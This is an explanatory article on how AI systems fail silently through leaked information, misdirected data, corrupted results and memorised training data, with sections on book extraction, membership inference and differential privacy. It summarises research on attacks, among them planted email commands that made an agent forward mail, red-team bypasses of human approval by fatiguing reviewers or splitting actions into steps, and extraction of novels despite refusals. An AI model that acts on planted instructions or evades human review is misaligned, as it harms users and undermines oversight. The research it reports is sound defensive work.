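# How AI systems fail without crashing: leaked information, misdirected data and silent corruption

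## What it means for an AI system to fail without crashing

In a silent failure, a system keeps running and reports no error, but its output or behaviour is wrong. AI systems can leak information. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of another user's conversations, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. AI systems can also send data to the wrong recipient. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft whitepaper of April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues planted commands in a harmless-looking email and got an AI email assistant to forward internal correspondence to an attacker. Other silent failures corrupt results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of the company's AI model, Claude, between August and early September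 2025.

### What ordinary monitoring measures

Companies that run online services monitor them automatically. Every reply from a web server carries a status code, such as 200 if the server handled the request or a number in the 500s if it failed. A program that cannot continue raises an exception, which goes into a log. Monitoring software also records latency (the time a reply takes) and sends regular health checks to see whether each machine still responds. When one of these measurements crosses a threshold, an engineer gets an alert.

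All of this measures whether a reply came back and how quickly, but not what the reply contained or who should have received it. A page showing a stranger's chat titles can load at normal speed with status code 200, and an email sent to the wrong address counts as delivered.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues faults in the software that relays requests to AI providers. It defines a failure as loud if standard monitoring produces a signal for it and silent if it passes every health check. Pandey and Singh argue that this difference almost entirely determines how severe a failure is, because engineers start working on a loud failure within minutes and nobody starts working on a silent one. Their argument is persuasive about how long a failure lasts, but it is harder to tell whether silent failures also do more damage, because the catalogue has only five entries and two of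 them are silent.

### How a language model is trained and served

Most of these systems contain a language model, which produces text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and choosing one. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. During training, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and has it predict each next token. The program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. What the model learned from the training text is mixed together in its parameters, so there is no table in which an engineer could look up one person's record and delete it.

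Serving means running the finished model for users, normally without changing its parameters. The provider loads copies of the model onto many machines, and routing software sends each request to one machine or a group of machines. The software there turns the text into tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some controlled randomness. It then appends that token and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

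A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and earlier turns. A basic chat model has no other record of the conversation, so the application resends the earlier turns with each new message. Because much of this text repeats from one request to the next, providers store the intermediate results of processing it in a prompt cache and reuse them to save time. One machine commonly handles requests from many customers at once, so their privacy depends on fairly ordinary bookkeeping about which result belongs to whom.

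An agent is a language model connected to tools it can act through, such as email or a file system. The model writes a request for a tool in a fixed format, an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Bryan and colleagues list five abilities, and most agents have some or all of them: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, keeping a memory, and working with other agents. Acting autonomously and changing the environment account for much of the added risk. A person using a chatbot sees its mistakes on a screen, but an agent can mistakenly send a message or overwrite a file before anyone has looked.

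### Why a wrong answer is hard to recognise

A programmer who writes a sorting routine can state exactly what it has to do, and a test can compare each output with that statement. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "summarise this contract", which is often why people use machine learning for such tasks. Testers instead use sample cases with known answers, from which they can learn little about the cases they did not think of.

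Correct outputs also vary. Two requests for the same summary may return different wordings that are both good, so a program cannot flag an answer just because it has changed. People also have trouble telling faults from normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the Claude faults of 2025 first looked like normal variation in performance, even though some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

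Variation in a model's output can also cause the next program to misread it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, describes a program that picked out the parts of a model's output by line number. When the model occasionally omitted a line, every later part moved up one place, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been. Tests for such code pass as long as their sample output has all its lines.

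A wrong answer can also have the same form as a correct one, as when a system gives a false date. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant drug. Researchers added malicious samples to the training data at a rate of 8 percent, and the recommended dose changed by about 75 percent for half of the patients. A dose that is wrong by that much is still a plausible-looking number, so it doesn't cause the software to raise an exception.

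### Gray failure, and what language models add

Engineers of large data centres knew a version of this problem before language models came into wide use. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines it using incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The paper describes a system, the applications that use it, an observer inside the system that monitors its health, and a reactor that starts repairs. Gray failure occurs when the system appears unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to the observer. The paper calls this mismatch differential observability.

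The simplest example involves a heartbeat, a signal a machine sends at intervals to show it is running. If the part that handles requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, customers get no service while the failure detector registers a healthy machine. Something similar happened in Azure, where bugs such as a faulty driver left virtual machines with severe network problems. Their heartbeats travelled by another route, through the host computer, so no repair began until a user complained.

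Spare equipment, the usual protection against breakdowns, can make gray failure worse. When a network switch crashes, traffic takes another path. When a switch merely drops some packets at random, traffic typically keeps flowing through it. Suppose a request fans out to *m* servers, each time through one of *n* core switches picked at random. The probability that the request crosses one particular switch is

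1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

If a request goes to 20 servers through four switches, it has a 99.7 percent chance of crossing any given switch. One bad switch therefore delays almost every request, and each switch the operator adds is another that could go bad. Huang and colleagues believe, based on their own experience with production systems, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents.

Their definition assumes that someone on the application's side can tell that something is wrong. If neither the application nor the observer notices a problem, the scheme classifies the case as no failure, or at most a latent one. A fluent false answer falls into this category because monitoring detects no fault and the user, satisfied with the answer, doesn't complain.

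Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent, false text. In the clearest case, a malformed character in scraped text cut off a request to a model, and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error message into the channel that the next program read its data from. The last model, which was supposed to find themes across a collection of notes, received error messages instead. It wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered this to the user as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which took a change of a few characters.

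The evidence here comes from a single system, studied by its owner, Wu, and by Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper. Over eight weeks they documented 22 incidents that automated checks had missed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and they classified these without independent annotators. People found about 70 percent of the incidents by looking at the output as users. Only four of the 22 involved fabrication. Although the system was built around language models, the rest had familiar causes, such as a skipped deployment step, an error message that lost its cause as it passed through several programs, or code that wrongly assumed where a file would be.

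### Leaks, misdirected data and corrupted results as security problems

Computer security traditionally classifies harms by which of three properties they damage. As Siva Kumar and colleagues define them for machine learning, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can reach it. Crashes, and most other failures that ordinary monitoring detects, are losses of availability. Leaks and misdirected data damage confidentiality, and corrupted results damage integrity.

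The fit is imperfect in places. In a leak, information escapes from somewhere the system held it, such as the model's parameters or a shared store, whereas misdirection is a normal act of communication with the wrong recipient. An assistant that emails a medical report to the wrong colleague may well have had permission to read the report and to send email, in which case it broke no access rule. A processor that miscalculates is not a "party", authorised or otherwise, so calling its wrong result a loss of integrity uses the word in its broader sense, that data are accurate and unaltered.

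| | Leaked information | Misdirected data | Corrupted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lost | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| Who can notice | Whoever sees the information; its owner often cannot | The recipient, or a sender who checks what went out | Someone who compares the result with a source or repeats the work |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No, though engineers can close the gap | Rarely, and only with the recipient's cooperation | Often, if a clean copy exists and nobody has yet acted on the result |
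| Is an attacker needed? | No, though one can provoke it | No, though one can provoke it | No, though one can provoke it |

### What the main classifications count

Microsoft has published three lists of AI failures since 2019, and each treats intent differently. The first, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, was written jointly with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and has 17 entries. Eleven are intentional failures, in which an adversary alters inputs, poisons training data, extracts private data or the model itself through queries, or tampers with a model that others will download. Seven of these break no access rule in the traditional sense, since the attacker may simply submit queries as any customer would.

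The other six are unintentional, by which Siva Kumar and colleagues mean that the system's output is "formally correct but completely unsafe". They include reward hacking (a system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not want), harmful side effects, and distribution shift (the data a model is used on differs from the data it was built on). All six concern wrong behaviour rather than accidental disclosure, so the 2019 list has no entry for the ChatGPT bug. It also has none for a defective processor, because the entry "common corruption" refers to noise, tilt and similar distortions in input images.

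Microsoft based its April 2025 taxonomy, which covers agents, on the work of its red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses), reviews across the company, and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy now separates security failures, which compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, instead of dividing them by intent. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already present in other AI systems. The whitepaper has 27 entries, ten of them unique to agents.

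Hypothetical scenarios include accidental failures of both security and safety. In one, data lose their classification label as they pass between agents, and a user sees material above their clearance. In another, an agent that adds entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the existing entries. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model unless agency adds something to them. They therefore don't list memorised training data, and they don't list hardware faults either.

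The update of June 2026 leans much further towards attack. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven entries after twelve months of red-team work on deployed agents:

- plug-ins and tool descriptions from outside suppliers that carry malicious instructions
- redirection of an agent's goal
- agents that claim false identities or permissions towards other agents
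- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- data introduced early in a session that bias later steps
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and of similar plug-in systems
- disclosure of an agent's own internal design

Nearly all of these seven failures require an adversary, although an agent may disclose its internal design in reply to a plain question. The contaminated session is the most clearly silent, because neither the planted data nor any later step looks abnormal by itself. The red team most consistently exploited an older entry, the bypass of human approval. It wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that did not individually seem to need review. Microsoft reports these frequencies only in words such as "very high". Because a red team tests what an attacker can cause, its results are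 weak evidence of how often agents do the same damage unprovoked.

Most work on accidental faults has come from elsewhere. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) classify faults by type, symptom and root cause. They argue that combining a language model with tools and long-running control creates failures that differ from those of ordinary software or a language model used alone. Wu first sorted incidents by the job or file that had failed, but abandoned that scheme because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs, and a single automatic check against it could protect them all.

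## How training data comes out in a model's answers

A language model can reproduce text from its training data, sometimes word for word, for a user who never had access to that text. A model has memorised a training passage if it assigns the passage a probability too high to be explained by how predictable the text is in general. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage. An attacker can do this on purpose, but someone who asks an ordinary question can also receive memorised text, and nothing in the answer shows where that text came from.

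### Why models memorise some passages

A model learns to predict the next token mostly by picking up grammar, facts and style, which also help it predict text it has never seen. No general rule predicts the digits of a phone number, so training can only raise their probability by fitting the parameters to that sequence. One adjustment is usually tiny, and later training on other text can undo it. If the same passage appears hundreds of times, the adjustments add up until the model, given the first few words, predicts each following word with near certainty.

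Models memorise text more when it is repeated in their training data, which *FictionalQA* (2025) describes as the most widely corroborated finding in this research, going back to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2019. According to *Merlin* (2026), Carlini's group later found that memorisation grows log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Merlin* also cites Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), who found that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact copies.

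In ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. To separate these causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, made-up biographies and test questions into a training collection, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The risk of memorisation depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the whole collection. When a password appeared only once, for example, models memorised it better if the collection was smaller. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and never again. These training runs are small by commercial standards (Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens), but the random assignment makes them unusually good evidence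 about what causes memorisation.

Larger models memorise more. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, memorisation roughly tripled between the 70-million-parameter model and the 12-billion-parameter one, according to *Beyond Frequency* (2025). The effect of rarity is less simple. A model can't work out an unusual string from anything else it has learned, so it must memorise the string to reproduce it correctly, but training adjusts the model to a rare string only a few times. Even so, models sometimes memorise text they have seen only once, according to earlier work cited in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026).

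Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller collection, carries its own risk because developers often go through the collection many times, repeating even records that occur in it only once. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on German hospital documents for 10 to 25 passes, on tasks that did not require the model to output anyone's name. They then gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter. After fine-tuning on 26,306 discharge summaries, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before. The original model had presumably not been trained on these private records, so its 25 correct completions were guesses. Both totals cover only 15 distinct names.

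Other results from the hospital study do not fit simple rules about leakage. How often a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often it came out. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 83 names before fine-tuning and 48 after. The smaller of the two hospital collections, with 2,553 pathology reports, leaked less than the larger one. Szep and colleagues attribute this partly to its size and partly to its having fewer names.

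Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on a creative-writing task. The models then reproduced up to 85–90 percent of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami led models to reproduce passages by more than 30 unrelated authors.

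### Early extraction studies

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted verbatim training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text included names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to OKdiario's *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*. Their 2023 work used what has become the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count an extraction if it produces the other 50 exactly.

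This test works poorly on chatbots, which answer a message instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that the memorised text was still there, by using simple, repetitive prompts to make the ChatGPT of the time output training data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text the model had probably seen. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*.

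### The probability of a passage

The standard test has the software pick the most probable token at every step, so it gives a plain yes or no. Users normally get an answer with some randomness in it, and the useful question is how often a passage would come out. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and all the tokens before it:

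P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Small differences in probability per token become large over a whole passage. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the passage's probability is about 0.005. With *k* independent tries at a passage of probability *P*, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*. The last column below shows the *k* at which this chance reaches 0.95.

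| Probability of each token | Probability of 50 tokens | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000000000000009 | about 3.4 quadrillion |

A passage in the third row would probably never appear for one curious user, but a service that answers millions of requests could produce it many times if enough of those requests contained the right opening words.

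*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B is prompted with the words before one passage, it continues the passage exactly with probability 0.143, or about one time in seven. The standard test misses this because it checks only the most probable continuation, which differs slightly from the book. Including two slightly altered continuations raises the probability to 0.36. On Wikipedia text, counting near-exact matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. A leaked medical history is just as harmful to the patient with a comma changed, so the higher figure is arguably the better measure of privacy risk.

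### Whole novels from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and often filter its output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four such models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. Most were books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorised by a Llama model, which made success more likely than with a random selection.

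The researchers first gave the model a short piece of a book's opening, typically a sentence or two, and told it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any more of the text. They then compared the entire output with the original. Their score counts only words in long matching blocks that appear in the same order as in the book, so a shared phrase or a familiar plot adds nothing. To calculate it, a program joined blocks separated by small gaps, discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words, and divided the number of remaining words by the length of the book.

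For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests | Did the researchers have to overcome refusals to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
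| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

Gemini complied with the opening request, although an output filter stopped some early runs until the researchers changed their settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the 4.0 percent it produced still amounts to about 3,200 words.

Most of the other experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Claude was the exception, reproducing at least 94 percent of four books: this novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of them got past the opening. This makes it unlikely that the models were just good at guessing how a novel continues.

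The results can't be used to rank the models because each figure comes from a single run, the settings differed between models, and the researchers looked for settings that produced the most text. All four companies have since released newer models, and by late November 2025 Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The procedure still worked on some of the tested systems in December 2025.

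### What counts as evidence of memorisation

Lawyers now cite this research in copyright cases, so it matters what a match between a model's output and its training data proves. Ahmed and colleagues point out that judges in two American cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court, however, held that memorised text can itself be an infringing copy, and an appeal is under way.

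Some studies treat a model's short matches with its training data as extraction, but a good model may complete a ten-token phrase correctly because the phrase is predictable. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) lists several such studies. By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025) argue that models can reproduce text verbatim even when it was not in their training data, so reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation.

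A test for memorisation can wrongly flag text that was not in a model's training data. A method from 2024 treats a sentence as memorised if researchers can construct a prompt, shorter than the sentence, that makes the model output it. The method succeeds with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also succeeds on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method cannot establish that it did.

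A method published in July 2026 uses a matched comparison. Researchers collect control passages that resemble the suspected training passages in source, format and length but cannot have been in the training data. They then apply the same prompts and scoring to both groups. Since the model can't have memorised the controls, their scores show how high a passage can score through ordinary predictability alone.

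The researchers set the threshold according to the false-positive rate they will accept. With *N* controls and an accepted rate α, they calculate *K* = α(*N* + 1), rounded down, and use the *K*th-highest control score as the threshold. With 5,000 controls and an accepted rate of 0.1 percent, *K* is 5, so a passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control. If the passage was not in the training data and is comparable to the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five is 5/5,001, just under 0.1 percent. A score below the threshold does not settle whether the model memorised the passage, since the model might reproduce it with another prompt.

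Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024. In the standard yes-or-no test with 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the controls. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the only control the model reproduced turned out to contain text from the training data.

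Longer passages thus give fewer matches but better evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and after subtraction of the controls' rate, 2.64 percent of the 50-token passages stood out as memorised, compared with 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones.

For books, the team compared a novel from the training data with a later book by the same author, and set the threshold at the highest score of any passage in the later book. They first removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the book they compared with *The Hunger Games*. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 percent of the book would come out exactly within 100,000 tries, because the thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷. A user making a thousand requests per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to see even a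 passage with probability 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and comes out within a realistic number of tries.

The book figures have weaker support than the Wikipedia ones because each relies on one later book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. However, they do not depend much on the exact threshold. Raising it 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*.

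Cooper and colleagues reply to Liu and Morris that text these studies treated as unseen may have had near-duplicates in the training data. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if the data contained a near-duplicate of it, which settles part of the dispute by definition. This is sensible for privacy, because the model exposes a person's address no matter which copy it learned from. Liu and Morris's objection is stronger when someone wants to prove that a company trained on one particular file.

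### Phone numbers and addresses in chatbot answers

In May 2026 Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review published an investigation into chatbots that give out people's real phone numbers. In one case, Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, got a WhatsApp message from a stranger who wanted help with the payment app PayBox. Google's Gemini had given Abraham's number as PayBox's customer service number, according to OKdiario's account of the investigation. Abraham did not work for PayBox, and the company had no customer service on WhatsApp.

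Guo also covered the work of three researchers who study how chatbots can be used to find personal information (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). One of them, Meira Gilbert, was testing Gemini when it gave her the personal mobile number of her colleague Yael Eiger, along with information about Eiger's research. After Guo's article appeared, a Gizmodo reporter tried several chatbots and wrote that ChatGPT had given out the reporter's own address and phone number (Gizmodo, 2026).

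Pérez Colomé (2026) describes a similar case from Spain in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*. Between August and October, an engineer called Fernando received at least eight messages or calls from people looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a car-cleaning service and a delivery of mangoes, among other things. One woman thought she was writing to a clinic and sent him details of the gynaecological treatment she wanted, so the wrong number exposed her private information as well as his. Where Fernando could identify the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case ChatGPT.

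It is tempting to treat all of this as memorised training data, but a number can reach an answer in at least three ways:

- The model memorised it during training.
- The chatbot ran a web search, placed a page in the context window and copied the number from there.
- The model made up a plausible number that happens to belong to someone.

Only the first case is extraction, and taking down the source page does not change a model already trained on it. In the second case, the model's parameters may contain nothing about the person, and the number can disappear from answers once the page and its copies are gone. In the third, the model gives a false answer that accidentally discloses a real person's number. The cases can also overlap, as when a chatbot correctly copies a number from a web page but attaches it to the wrong business.

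The published details don't show which of these happened to Abraham, Eiger or Fernando. Gizmodo describes the training-data explanation as an assumption. Independent random guesses are unlikely to keep producing the same number for unrelated businesses, but models do not choose digits at random and could repeatedly make up the same number. A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation when search is on, so an investigator would switch it off, ask many times, and compare how often the model produces the number with how often it produces equally ordinary numbers that never appeared online.

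It is also unclear how common the problem is. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet for a fee, told Guo that customer queries about generative AI had risen 400 percent in seven months. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a large increase, and queries reflect publicity as well as leaks.

### Membership inference

Sometimes the presence of a record in the training data is itself sensitive. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was among them learns that the person has had cancer, even if the model never reproduces a word of the record. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data.

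The simplest attack to find out whether a text was in a model's training data measures the model's loss on that text. The loss is low if the model assigns the text a high probability, and the attacker takes a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But easy text also has a low loss. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, including the text for some models and leaving it out for others. The attacker then checks which group's losses on the text are closer to the target model's loss.

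Researchers commonly report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Several earlier studies reported values around 0.8 for language models, but they treated texts published before a model's training cutoff as training texts and later ones as outside texts. An attack can do well on that test just by telling old text from new.

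Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by splitting a single collection at random. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each main attack. With a typical amount of training data and one pass over it, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model of 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker here too. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

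Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could tell whether a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it from the model. Testing a model for one of these risks therefore doesn't test it for the other. The figures are also averages, so an individual's record can be unusually exposed even when the average is low.

Comparison texts remain a problem in 2026. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) applies the simple loss test to OLMo 2, using counts of how often each sentence occurs in the training data. The test scored 0.83 at distinguishing twelve famous sentences with very many copies from versions with one word changed, and 0.94 at distinguishing the same twelve from newly written modern sentences. For sentences with fewer copies, it scored only 0.60. The margins of error are wide because there were only twelve sentences (0.65 to 0.98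 for the first score), but the higher score against modern sentences is consistent with the criticism of the earlier studies.

Fine-tuned models are easier to attack because the original model, which was not trained on the new records, can serve as a ready-made point of comparison. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) requires no training and runs each text once through each of two models, while an earlier method needed about 42 runs. The computation required, which keeps the strongest attacks from being used on the largest models, is therefore a much smaller obstacle to attacking a model that a hospital or law firm has adapted to its own files.

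## Methods that limit what a model can reveal about its training data

Developers can act against memorisation before, during or after training, or when the model answers a user. Only differential privacy, which is applied during training, sets a mathematical limit on what one record can reveal, but it also reduces accuracy the most.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

Models memorise repeated text most, so the easiest defence is to keep only one copy of each passage. Deduplication software searches the training collection for identical or nearly identical text and deletes the extra copies. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which deduplication lowered the success rate of extraction attacks.

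Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repeating a secret in fine-tuning data affects whether a model reproduces it. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data, then gave the model the text that came before each one. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. The model reproduced none of the secrets after one copy, 36 percent after five, 90 percent after ten and 98 percent after fifty. Deduplication would have reduced each repeated secret to a single copy.

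Removing duplicate text helps less when the same fact appears in different passages. Fifty different letters to one patient can contain the same address, and a program that compares passages will keep them all. Developers also repeat good material on purpose. Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states that a document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the figure was below three.

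Google also filtered certain personal information out of that data. Phone numbers and email addresses have a regular form that a program can search for, but names do not. Szep and colleagues had to combine search patterns, a language model and manual checks to find the personal details in their hospital discharge summaries. Neither filtering nor deduplication guarantees anything about the finished model, which can still memorise whatever the software missed.

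### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a trained model does. It applies to training procedures that involve chance, so that the same data can lead to many different models, each with some probability. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible models, for example all those that would complete a certain phone number correctly. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

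P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε is small, the two collections produce any given model with nearly the same probability, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. The term δ allows rare exceptions. A program that published all its data with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition, so developers choose a very small δ.

When δ = 0, known as pure differential privacy, ε directly limits how much more certain an attacker can become that a record was in the training data. Suppose ε is 2 and an attacker starts out 50 percent certain, or at odds of 1 to 1. Anything they observe is at most e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable with the record as without it. Their odds can therefore rise to at most 7.39 to 1, which is a certainty of 7.39/8.39, or about 88 percent. An attacker who starts at 1 percent can reach at most about 7 percent.

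### One step of private training

Most private training of neural networks uses an algorithm called DP-SGD. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, write it out in full. In outline, one step goes like this:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples, giving every example in the collection the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes the gradient of each example separately. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the model's error on that example changes as the parameter changes.
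3. It measures the length of each gradient and scales down any that is longer than a fixed limit *C*. If *C* is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds the gradients together.
5. It adds random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is *C* times a chosen multiplier σ.
6. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.

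After step 3, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most *C*. The size of the noise is proportional to *C*, so an observer can't reliably tell whether a small shift came from the example or from chance. Each training step reveals a little more information, and the developers' accounting software calculates the total ε for the run.

The noise does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch reduces its effect. VaultGemma's developers used a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, for 100,000 steps. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy.

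### The unit of protection

The definition protects one record, and developers decide what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together, so a sequence may hold part of one person's file or pieces of several unrelated pages.

Sinha and McKenna write that if a private fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. Two identical sequences count as two units. With *k* copies, an attacker compares training on all of them with training on none, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε). The table shows the highest certainty that an attacker who starts at 50 percent can reach under pure differential privacy.

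| ε | One copy | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.995% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |

These are upper limits, and an attacker will usually learn less. A developer who knows which records belong to which person can set the limit per person, so that it covers everything that person contributed. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where the data allow it, but text from the web mostly does not.

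### VaultGemma

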